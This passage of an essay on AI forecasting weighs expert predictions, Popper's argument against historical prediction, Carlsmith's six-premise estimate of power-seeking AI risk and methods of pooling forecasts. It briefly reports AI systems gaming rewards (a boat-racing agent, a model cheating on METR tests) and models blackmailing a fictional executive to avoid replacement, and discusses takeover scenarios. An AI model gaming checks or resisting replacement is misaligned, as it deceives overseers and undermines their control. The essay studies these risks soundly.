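Some doubters relied on a pattern rather than an explanation, noting that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9 percent by the end of 2027 and 19 percent by the end of 2030. The median expert gave 10 and 20 percent. Panelists may have reached these numbers in other ways, but assuming that AI made no difference to the rate would give about the same result.

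Other doubters explained what the technology could not do. One expert wrote that current models could apply known techniques but could not do creative mathematics at all, and that their new results would be very easy for top mathematicians. This may well have been true in September 2025, but it was irrelevant to 2026 because different models solved the problems.

Several panelists thought that language models could never do it and that AI would need an entirely new architecture. This looks false, because Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which is a language model unless Anthropic has changed its design more than outsiders know.

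A third group thought the problems required deep conceptual breakthroughs. If the proofs contain such breakthroughs, these panelists were right about the problems but underestimated AI. If the proofs combine familiar ideas at enormous length, the panelists may have been right about AI's limits and overestimated what the problems required. Mathematicians will have to understand the proofs before anyone can tell which is the case.

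One panelist raised a subtler difficulty about training. Reinforcement learning needs problems for which good answers can be rewarded, and it was unclear how developers could provide these for mathematics beyond human ability. Many of the optimists had noticed that mathematics is unusually easy to verify. A computer can check a proof that no person could have found, so a developer can reward a model for it without knowing the answer beforehand. Both sides were reasoning about reinforcement learning, but the optimists seem to have better understood how it could reward answers in mathematics.

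The optimists were also partly lucky. Many cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier-Stokes, and a rival company, OpenAI, announced a solution about two months after that period ended.

Doubters could also cite the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium Prize Problems. But a mathematician can know how hard a problem is without knowing how quickly AI will improve. An explanation of why current AI can't do something supports a forecast that AI won't do it by a given date only if developers, whose job is to remove such obstacles, won't have removed this one by then.

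### Tendencies and dates

Some claims about how AI works describe tendencies, though people often treat them as forecasts. Instrumental convergence, for example, is the claim that a capable agent has a reason to acquire money and computing power whatever it wants, because they help with almost any goal. It doesn't imply a date, and it could be true even if nobody ever built such an agent, or if people always stopped the agents from getting what they sought.

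Turning the tendency into a dated forecast requires further claims. Suppose a researcher gives a 50 percent chance that developers will build sufficiently capable agents by 2040, a 60 percent chance that such agents would seek resources against people's wishes, and a 10 percent chance that people would then fail to restrain them. Multiplying these gives a 3 percent chance of losing control in this way by 2040. If a new argument made the researcher certain that such agents would seek resources against people's wishes, the figure would rise only to 5 percent. If the researcher instead raised the chance that people fail to restrain them from 10 to 50 percent, it would rise to 15 percent.

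Instrumental convergence does not imply any particular date for AGI, so a missed date does not refute it. The tendency it describes can still be tested before 2040. Someone who accepts it might predict that, as models become more capable and take on longer tasks, they will more often collect passwords or computing time that the tasks don't require. If experiments kept finding no such increase, supporters would need to explain why the idea applied to later systems but not to these.

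## Whether anyone can be an expert on systems not yet built

Some people think nobody can be an expert on the AI of 2050 or 2100, however well they understand today's systems. They may argue that there is nothing yet to study, that nobody can predict discoveries, or that later systems will be too different from present ones.

### Expertise without an object

A cardiologist has hearts to study and a geologist has rocks, but an expert on future AI seems to have nothing comparable. Set out in steps, the argument is:

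1. An expert on something must be able to study it.
2. Nobody can study a thing that does not exist.
3. The AI systems of 2050 do not exist.
4. So nobody in 2026 is an expert on them.

Experts in other fields know a lot about things that don't exist yet or no longer do. Engineers can judge from drawings whether an unbuilt bridge will carry its traffic. Astronomers can predict eclipses decades ahead, and palaeontologists are experts on *Tyrannosaurus*, which died out 66 million years ago. Physicists also knew much about the Higgs boson before they detected it in 2012. Their theory did not give the particle's mass, but they had calculated how it would decay for each possible mass, so they knew what to look for.

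Experts do not necessarily need to observe what they study, but they do need evidence connected with it, through either its causes or its effects. Palaeontologists study extinct animals from fossils. Engineers study unbuilt bridges using drawings, tests of steel and concrete, and a theory of how loads spread through a structure.

Such evidence can still mislead. Many physicists expected the collider that found the Higgs boson to find supersymmetric particles too, but so far it has found none. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State were experts on suspension bridges, but it collapsed in a wind in 1940, four months after it opened. Its deck was lighter and more flexible than those of earlier long bridges, and the designers had not understood what wind could do to it.

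Nobody can observe future AI yet, so anyone who studies it has to study its causes. Many of the causes of next year's models already exist, since companies have bought the chips, chosen most of the methods and trained smaller versions. Their engineers, much like bridge designers, can work from plans, but nobody has plans for the systems of 2050. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argued in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that without detailed plans for a human-level AI, researchers had little chance to form hypotheses about it and test them.

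### Popper and the invention of the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved in the 1950s that nobody can predict the course of history. He was arguing mainly against Marxists, who believed that economic laws would bring about the end of capitalism, as Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* explains. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay against giving priority to the very long-term future, applies his argument to AI. Its core is short:

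1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's first premise is hard to deny, but the growth of knowledge can strongly influence history without deciding all of it. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish *grind*, progress that comes reliably from hard work and resources, from *insight*, which requires new ideas. A company that improves its models by buying more chips is relying mostly on grind. Popper himself accepted this limit, saying that his argument ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them.

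Popper supported the second premise by writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the argument, gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery. Popper also had a longer proof, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, if a machine worked out today everything it was going to work out by tomorrow, it would already have done tomorrow's work.

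One objection is that people can often predict what someone else will find out. A physics teacher knows what students will discover when they time a pendulum. Popper could answer that the teacher knows this only because someone already discovered it, and that no one already knows what humanity as a whole has yet to discover.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a simpler example in *After Virtue*, which The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarises. Nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because explaining what a wheel is would have meant inventing it.

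This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can predict that a discovery will come, or when, without knowing its content. A villager tired of dragging logs could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move them. Similarly, LEAP's panelists didn't need a proof to estimate the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 people, most of them AI researchers or theorists, made predictions about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. About a third of respondents (32.5 percent) thought that completely unknown methods might be among the main contributors. Most respondents still gave dates, and the median year for a 50 percent chance of such machines was 2040. Someone can consistently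 estimate a date without knowing which methods will be used, though the respondents' dates may still have been poor.

Predicted dates are especially doubtful when a discovery depends on insight. Armstrong and colleagues used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of something very hard to date. Alpöge and Claude found a proof 12 years later, much sooner than forecasters expected.

Popper's argument is also stronger about the consequences of a discovery. The villager could not have foreseen gears, water mills or paved roads, because these depend on what a wheel is like. Someone in 2026 can estimate the chance that researchers will find a reliable way to control very capable AI by 2040. But whether companies would use that method depends on how much it costs and how much it slows their systems down, and nobody can know either without knowing what the method is.

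MacIntyre lists three other reasons why human affairs are hard to predict. People can't predict their own choices before making them, rivals act on guesses about each other, and trivial accidents can have large effects. All three apply to AI companies. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), he concluded that attempts at scientific explanation in the social sciences were bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, replied that this would make social science impossible, and rejected his position. MacIntyre later accepted that modest predictions are possible.

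Much of this dispute depends on how precise a prediction has to be. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2025) takes successful prediction in social science to mean predicting, with some probability, roughly how a social system will develop. It doesn't require knowing what an organisation will do on a particular day. By this standard, MacIntyre's reasons should make forecasts of AI less precise, but they don't make expertise impossible.

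### Systems that differ in kind

Even someone who could predict when new AI systems will arrive might know little about how they will behave. The argument for this also has two premises:

1. Future AI systems may differ in kind from present ones.
2. Knowledge of one kind of system does not carry over to another kind.
3. So knowledge of present systems may not make anyone an expert on future ones.

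It is hard to say what a difference in kind would be. One possibility comes from philosophers who write about emergence. They call a property of a system *strongly emergent* if nobody could predict it even with complete knowledge of the system's parts, and *weakly emergent* if people fail to predict it only because they don't know enough. If future AI had strongly emergent abilities, studying its components would never reveal them. But someone would need to show that it would have such abilities, and Lohse rejects three arguments that social systems have strongly emergent properties.

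Lohse also discusses a case between the two, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of a city. In the model, two types of people each want to avoid having too many neighbours of the other type, say more than 70 percent. The city becomes segregated although everyone would accept a mixed street. Nobody can deduce the final pattern without running the model step by step, but Lohse still counts it as predictable because a computer can run the model much faster than people move house.

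Large AI models may be unpredictable in a similar way but without the shortcut. An exact simulation of an AI model would have to do everything the model does, so developers would have to build the model to run the simulation. Instead, they experiment on smaller models, which may lack the abilities that matter.

A more useful definition would depend on the claim being made. A new system differs in kind for a given claim if the reasons for believing the claim don't apply to it. For example, researchers can look for deception in some models by reading the reasoning the models write out before they answer. A later model that reasoned only in numbers nobody could interpret would differ in kind as far as this method is concerned. It might not differ in kind for the claim that more computing power reduces a model's errors in predicting text.

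On this definition the second premise is plainly true, so the conclusion depends on how likely a relevant change is. Suppose a researcher is 90 percent sure of a claim if nothing relevant changes, but would be only 50 percent sure after a relevant change. If each generation of models has a 10 percent chance of bringing such a change, the researcher should be 50 + 40 × 0.9ⁿ percent sure after *n* generations. Knowledge of present systems therefore loses its value gradually, and the researcher should be 86 percent sure after one generation, 74 percent after five and 55 percent after twenty.

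Sceptics sometimes use the difference-in-kind argument against warnings, saying that experiments on today's models show nothing about superintelligence. The argument also applies to confident reassurance based on existing systems. Some researchers in Field's survey thought that people can always turn AI off. If they think this because people have been able to turn off earlier systems, then by the same argument that experience doesn't show that people could turn off a superintelligence. Someone who accepts the argument can still say that nobody has shown catastrophe to be likely, but can't use the harmlessness of present systems as evidence that it is very unlikely.

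### What can be true of every system of a kind

The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge shows that knowledge about a class of things can fail to apply to a new member. But some claims about a class are true for reasons that also apply to members not yet built, and a person who knows those reasons knows something about future systems.

The clearest examples of what we can know about systems not yet built come from the theory of computation. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. So even in 2100, no scanner will be able to correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave safely.

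People can easily read too much into such results. Developers may still be able to prove that one particular program is safe, or build only programs for which they have such a proof. Armstrong and colleagues give another example, a theorem that no algorithm can outperform all others in every circumstance. An algorithm could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so the theorem doesn't rule out general artificial intelligence, even though it seems to.

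Popper's own proof is a claim of this type. If no calculating machine can predict its own future results, Popper knew something in the 1950s about every calculating machine of 2100. So his argument can't show that people know nothing about machines not yet built.

Economists can also analyze future developers' incentives without knowing what they will build. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The test is worth $50 million to society but only $5 million to a company that would have to pay for just a tenth of the damage, so the company would save money by skipping it. This is true whether the system is a language model or something nobody has thought of. That could change if governments made companies pay for all the damage, or if companies no longer made the decision.

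Behaviour that recurs across generations of models is weaker evidence, because the next generation may be the exception. In 2016, OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle and hit the same targets without finishing the race. In 2026, METR found that a far more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on some of its tests. The two systems have little in common except that their developers trained them with rewards, and a reward rarely measures exactly what a developer wants.

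This shared cause is a reason to expect similar behaviour from later systems, as long as developers train them with imperfect rewards. Other faults had causes that developers could remove. Early image generators often drew hands with six fingers, but an expert who predicted that all future ones would do the same would have been wrong within a few years.

### From "if" to "now"

An expert can also make conditional claims about future systems, much as an engineer can say that a bridge of a certain design would fall in a storm. This *conditional expertise* does not require skill at predicting what people will do.

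The researcher Max Daniel argued that forecasting AI is harder than forecasting the climate but not a different kind of problem. The essay that applies Popper's argument to AI, which is partly a reply to Daniel, maintains that the two do differ in kind, because physical laws hold everywhere and always, whereas trends such as the growth of computing power stop. Climate physics is certainly better established than anything in AI forecasting, but the amount of carbon dioxide in the air in 2080 depends partly on future inventions, which no physical law predicts. Climate scientists therefore estimate how much warming would follow from various levels of emissions. Someone who knows how training shapes a model's behaviour could make similar estimates for various ways of building AI, though from much weaker theories.

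The danger with conditional claims about future systems is that people forget the condition. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, found this in debates about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, and calls it "foreshortening the conditional". A writer starts with something that might become possible and ends with a problem that needs attention now, as though it were certain to arrive. One of Nordmann's examples is the argument that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, we need to change criminal law to hold machines responsible.

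Nordmann contrasts such arguments with the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if global warming continues at its current rate. This claim leads people to ask whether the warming will continue and whether they can stop it, which are questions about the present, while the arguments he criticises skip this step. He adds that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for existing technologies.

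Nordmann is right to warn against careless reasoning, but people can prepare for something without believing it will happen, as they do when they insure a house against fire. His list of speculative futures also shows how hard it is to tell which ones deserve attention. It includes molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, which still looks remote. But AI agents can now do a week's work by themselves, so courts and legislators need to know who is responsible for what an agent does. A sensible rule would be to state how likely the condition is whenever one uses the conclusion, and to update that estimate as evidence comes in.

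### Five famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues tested how well people had predicted AI that had not yet been built. They restated each prediction so that it could turn out false, looked for hidden assumptions, and judged it by what people knew at the time. When a prediction extended a past pattern into the future, they asked whether the pattern would still have held if history had gone slightly differently.

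A study of 257 predictions made from 1950 to 2012 found little value in predictions of dates. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation of the predicted dates was 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. Over a third of all the predictions with dates put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

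Armstrong and colleagues then examined five famous cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The workshop's organisers expected ten researchers to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They had as good a claim to be experts on AI as anyone alive, and their plan was careful, but progress was far slower than they expected. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought machines still had not mastered any of the tasks. In late 2026, machines use language fluently and are speeding up AI research. The organisers were right that machines could do such things, but their timing was off by decades. They also expected to start from precise descriptions of intelligence, whereas language models learn mostly from examples.

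Hubert Dreyfus, who with his brother later described the five stages of skill, was an outsider to AI when he compared it to alchemy in 1965. He correctly predicted that the early excitement would fade, and he identified real obstacles, such as ambiguity and the importance of context. But he was wrong to suggest that digital computers were close to their limits. The systems that have since overcome those obstacles run on digital computers, though they don't rely on the explicit rules he criticised.

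In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. He could give perfect answers without understanding Chinese, and he argued that a computer running a program would not understand it either. His argument puts no limit on what computers can do, so Claude's mathematical successes don't refute it. Armstrong and colleagues drew testable predictions from Searle's wider reasoning. One was that programs that only manipulate symbols with labels such as "red" and "block" would not succeed, and this has held up. Another was that, other things being equal, a team using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one programming ordinary computers. Ordinary computers are well ahead in 2026, but companies spent far more on them, so other things were not equal.

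The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 statements from the book and found 42 percent true or weakly true. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 of 108 predictions and 127 of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model, in which computing power keeps growing exponentially, deserved more trust than his judgment. The model looks even better in 2026. They also drew from the book a prediction that people would perceive feelings in machines very unlike themselves, as many chatbot users now do.

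The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would develop drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, an early version of instrumental convergence. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had shown that AI systems *could* develop such drives, but not that they very likely *would*. Many intelligent people turn down chances to gain money and power, and an AI might consider it dangerous to turn itself into a single-minded maximiser. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. This supports the claim that AI systems could develop such drives, but it is limited evidence that they very likely would, because the testers deliberately left the models few other options.

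Dreyfus and Omohundro did well where they described an obstacle or a tendency without needing to know which discoveries would come next. Ordinary language, for example, would be ambiguous whatever researchers invented. Dreyfus went wrong when he treated an obstacle as a permanent limit, and Omohundro went beyond his evidence when he treated a possible tendency as almost universal.

Five famous cases are also a poor sample of philosophical arguments, because people tend to forget the bad ones. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that one of Kurt Gödel's theorems made AI impossible. The only testable prediction that Armstrong and colleagues could draw from his argument was that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AI.

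### How expertise declines with distance

The table gives a rough estimate of how much expertise the best-informed people can have in 2026.

| Question | One year ahead | Ten years ahead | In 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What no computer program can do | Full | Full | Full |
| How a system would behave if people built it in a stated way | Good, if it resembles tested systems | Some, if the same reasons apply | Little beyond general tendencies |
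| How developers' incentives affect safety | Good | Some | Little, as companies and laws may be very different |
| What AI will be able to do, and when | Some | Little | Almost none |
| What new ideas researchers will have | Little, mostly inside companies | Almost none | None |

The grades for one year ahead are higher mainly because much of what will determine the results already exists. They would be lower in a year with an unexpected discovery. Someone graded as having "little" expertise on AI ten years ahead may still be able to recognise that 99 percent confidence in a date is too high.

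Probably no one can tell a legislator what year AGI will arrive, unless it is very close. But some people can give an expert answer about what tends to go wrong when companies train systems with imperfect rewards, and that answer will remain useful for as long as companies train systems that way.

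## Questions that no single field can answer

Nobody is an expert in every field that bears on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. One way to make such a question manageable is to split it into parts and estimate each separately. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems gain power that nobody meant to give them.

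### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. The report is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could do with more power.

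Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six figures gives the probability that all the premises are true. The fields in the table are a rough guide to who would know most about each premise.

| Premise, by 2070 | Main field | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | Machine learning | 65% | 65% |
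| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Economics | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | Alignment research | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | Computer security and regulation | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Political science and military strategy | 40% | 5.4% |
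| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's potential | Ethics | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and thought he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. In November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic, he put the probability that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, this time without a 2070 deadline. According to *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that builds on his report, he does not seem to have published which of the six figures he changed in 2022. An economist or a security engineer therefore can't tell whether evidence from their own field changed his mind.

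He put more careful work into some of his figures than others. For the first premise, he relied on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by colleagues' investigations and expert opinion. He says he hadn't thought very much about the sixth premise, although it is the closest to his training.

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI gave very different estimates of that risk. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares put it at 77 percent in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002 percent, mainly because he gave the report's third premise a probability of 0.1 percent and its fifth 0.5 percent.

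### Why averaging the specialists is not enough

If nobody knows all six fields, an obvious remedy is to ask several specialists and average their answers. But the result depends on what one averages. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent premises, A and B, and two experts give these probabilities:

| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second expert | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
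| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Both experts put the probability of the catastrophe at 9 percent, so averaging their conclusions also gives 9 percent. Averaging their probabilities for each premise and then multiplying those averages gives 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5), which neither of them believes.

The general rule for two premises is

average of the conclusions = product of the premise averages + covariance

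where the covariance measures whether people who give A a high probability also tend to give B one. Here it is −0.16, because each expert worries about what the other dismisses. If one expert had said 0.9 to both premises and the other 0.1 to both, it would be +0.16. Averaging the conclusions would then give 41 percent, while averaging by premise would still give 25.

The same choice matters with real forecasts. Good Judgment asked superforecasters how likely each of Carlsmith's six premises was, and Carlsmith reports that in May 2023 their combined estimates were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent. These multiply to 0.2 percent, but the superforecasters' combined estimate for all six premises being true was 1 percent. The forecasters most worried about one premise may also have been the most worried about others, or some may have estimated the conclusion without multiplying.

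Neither kind of average accounts for which expert knows more about which premise. If the first expert specialises in A and the second in B, we should take 0.9 from each, and the answer is 81 percent. If their specialties are reversed, the answer is 1 percent. Someone who has all four numbers but doesn't know which expert to trust on which premise has learned very little.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters present a similar problem:

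| | Premises 1–3 | Premises 4–6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 20.8% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters | 41.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters gave the premises about the technology twice the combined probability, and the premises about what would follow about one-fiftieth. Combining their estimate for the first half with Carlsmith's for the second gives an overall probability of about 10 percent, while the reverse gives about 0.1 percent. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about governments and conflicts, which is a reason to prefer their estimate for the second half. But none of those questions involved an adversary more capable than people, and the sixth premise is a question of ethics, on which they have no track record.

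### A panel that contradicts itself

Experts who vote yes or no face a version of this problem that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three panelists agree that a catastrophe will happen if and only if companies release AI that seeks power and governments then fail to contain it.

| | Companies release it | Governments fail to contain it | Catastrophe |
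|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economist | Yes | No | No |
| Political scientist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panelist is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that every procedure that counts everyone equally and treats every proposition in the same way, including majority voting, fails to give complete and consistent answers for some combinations of opinions.

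A panel can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. Voting on the premises seems better when the panelists come from different fields, because outsiders can then see which claim to check. It also lets the panel give the political scientist more say about governments and the engineer more say about companies' systems. In this example, though, the panel would announce a catastrophe that only one of its three members, the engineer, expects. It would do the same if it deferred entirely to the engineer on the first premise and to the political scientist on the second.

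### Dependence and uncertainty

Carlsmith can multiply his probabilities only because each is conditional on the premises before it. A political scientist asked about the fifth premise therefore has to imagine a world where APS systems exist, are hard to make safe, and have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Imagining that world accurately requires understanding the other fields.

Specialists who don't understand each other's estimates may count the same safeguard twice. Suppose an engineer lowers their estimate of the chance of serious damage from 40 percent to 20 because companies monitor their systems. A security specialist estimates the chance that such damage would become uncontrollable, and lowers it from 20 percent to 10 for the same reason. Multiplying the two gives a 2 percent chance of uncontrollable damage. But the second estimate applies only if serious damage has already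 happened, in which case the monitoring has probably failed. Without the second reduction, the answer is 4 percent. Each specialist reasoned sensibly about their own question, so only someone who looked at both would notice the mistake.

Small errors in the probabilities also compound. Increasing each of Carlsmith's first five by a tenth, so that 65 percent becomes 71.5, for example, raises the result from 5.1 to 8.3 percent. When he entered low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He adds that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

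*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* makes a different point about uncertainty, which is that the average risk can be much higher than the typical result. Suppose we calculate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of three premises, and research would eventually show each probability to be either 90 or 10 percent, with equal chances. Today we should put each at 50 percent, which makes the risk 12.5 percent. Most of that average comes from the one-in-eight chance that research would show all three to be 90 percent, which would make the risk 73 percent. Half the time, research would show at least two to be 10 percent, and the risk would be below 1 percent.

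The essay applies this reasoning to a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. It concludes that the risk from out-of-control AGI, once AGI exists, is more likely than not below 3 percent. The product of the respondents' average answers was 18.7 percent. These figures are compatible because the first describes the typical result and the second is an average. For a legislator who has to act before the research is done, the average is the relevant probability. The essay's conclusion is more useful to someone choosing what to study, because it shows how much they could learn by finding out which case we are in.

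The calculation also assumes that the uncertainties are independent. If the three premises in the example shared a cause, so that research would give either all of them a probability of 0.9 or all of them a probability of 0.1, the risk today would be 36.5 percent instead of 12.5 percent. A shared cause is plausible for AI, because if models turn out to be good at hiding their aims, they will be harder to make safe, more likely to do damage and harder to stop.

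### Whether long chains make a risk look too small

Some of Carlsmith's reviewers thought the number of premises had lowered his estimate. People are often reluctant to give any claim a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 percent can't go above about 12 percent for a conclusion with 20 premises (0.9²⁰), however strong the evidence for it. People may also fail to fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one, and a catastrophe may happen in a way the premises leave out. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares used only three premises and suspected that even 77 percent was too low, partly for this reason.

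The choice of which outcome to break into steps matters too. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objects that Carlsmith lists what must happen for a catastrophe, when he could have listed what must happen for people to reach lasting safety. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe requires six things, each with a 60 percent chance given the ones before, and safety requires five things, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before. Multiplying these gives about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 33 percent chance of safety. If every future ends in one or the other, the two should add up to 100 percent, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

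Carlsmith anticipated some of this. In an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He also restated it as an argument that people will be fine. He admits this was a weak test, because he was used to the six premises and had tried to make all his answers agree. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that refusing to divide a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many things must all be true. A vivid story about an AI takeover may seem likely as a whole to someone who would doubt several of its steps.

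The survey in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives some evidence about the size of the effect, because respondents estimated the steps and also estimated the conclusion directly.

| | Product of the average steps | Average direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Self-described experts | 29.6% | 39.1% |

The direct estimates are higher, as the critics would expect, but only by about a quarter to a third. Part of the gap may not be bias, because if the same respondents were pessimistic about every step, the product of the averages would be lower than the average conclusion even if each person had multiplied perfectly. The survey also can't show which column is closer to the truth. Researchers could test this with composite questions that resolve within a year or two, asking some forecasters for a single probability and others for the probability of each step.

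### Relying on people one cannot check

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. Each had to trust colleagues whose work they were not competent to check. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. On either view, experts normally depend on others, and a question that spans several fields may still be answerable even if no individual can answer it alone.

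The 99 physicists had advantages that people working on AI catastrophe lack. They had the same training, they knew whose work had held up before, and a mistake in one part of the experiment would often have shown up in another. The fields in Carlsmith's table have no common experiment that would expose mistakes in this way.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram is more pessimistic. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), he argues that specialists now work by such different standards that they can't properly assess one another's conclusions. For instance, a security engineer may call a system unsafe if an attack on it is possible, while an economist may ask whether anyone would gain enough from the attack to attempt it. If a model alarms the engineer but not the economist, an outsider can't easily tell whether they have different evidence or different standards. Multiplying their probabilities would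 treat the two numbers as if they meant the same thing.

Millgram's worry is serious, but Collins's experience with physicists suggests that people can learn another field's standards. Collins took about ten years to become fluent in one specialty, and at that rate learning Carlsmith's six fields would take 60 years. But someone who wants to combine the premises only needs to know enough about one question in each field to see what the specialists are assuming, which is much narrower than what Collins learned.

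### Whether combining fields is an expertise

In 2020, Gabriele Bammer, who studies how researchers work on complex problems, and colleagues argued that integrating research is an expertise in its own right. They describe it as partly contributory expertise, with its own methods for framing a problem and combining different kinds of knowledge. They also found that this expertise is scattered among communities that rarely learn from each other, and that much of it is tacit. This makes it hard to identify who has it.

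Integration differs from referred expertise, which applies one field's knowledge to another, because it requires skill in fitting the fields together. Part of this skill is recognising what kind of disagreement people are having. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates from Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises behind those debates into definitional, factual, causal and moral. If an integrator found that two specialists disagreed only about the meaning of "catastrophe", they would not average the specialists' probabilities.

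Showing that someone has this expertise would take at least three kinds of evidence. Specialists in each field should agree that the integrator has stated their views and assumptions correctly. The integrator should also find mistakes that the specialists missed, such as a safeguard counted twice. Finally, the integrator's forecasts on composite questions should be more accurate than a mechanical combination of the specialists' answers.

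Researchers could test accuracy now with questions such as whether a tenth of a country's hospitals will let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval by 2028. The answer depends on medicine, law, insurance and AI. If someone beat specialists' pooled forecasts on a few hundred varied questions like this, we would have good evidence that they can combine knowledge from several fields to make short-term forecasts. Superforecasters may already have some of this skill, since many geopolitical questions involve several subjects. However, they did no better than domain experts in the XPT and did worse on its AI questions.

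Carlsmith's report does best on the first two kinds of evidence. Carlsmith recalls that his team at Open Philanthropy wanted to let people who didn't trust its staff follow its reasoning and point out mistakes. An economist who knows nothing about alignment can still examine the second premise. This makes the report useful for integrating the fields, whatever one thinks of its probabilities, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith can combine the premises accurately.

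### What happened when the two sides worked together

If people disagree about AI catastrophe mainly because they know different fields, learning from each other should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to narrow the disagreement this way in April and May 2023, after the XPT had revealed large disagreements about extinction.

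The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in effective altruism had recommended them. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

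| Median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

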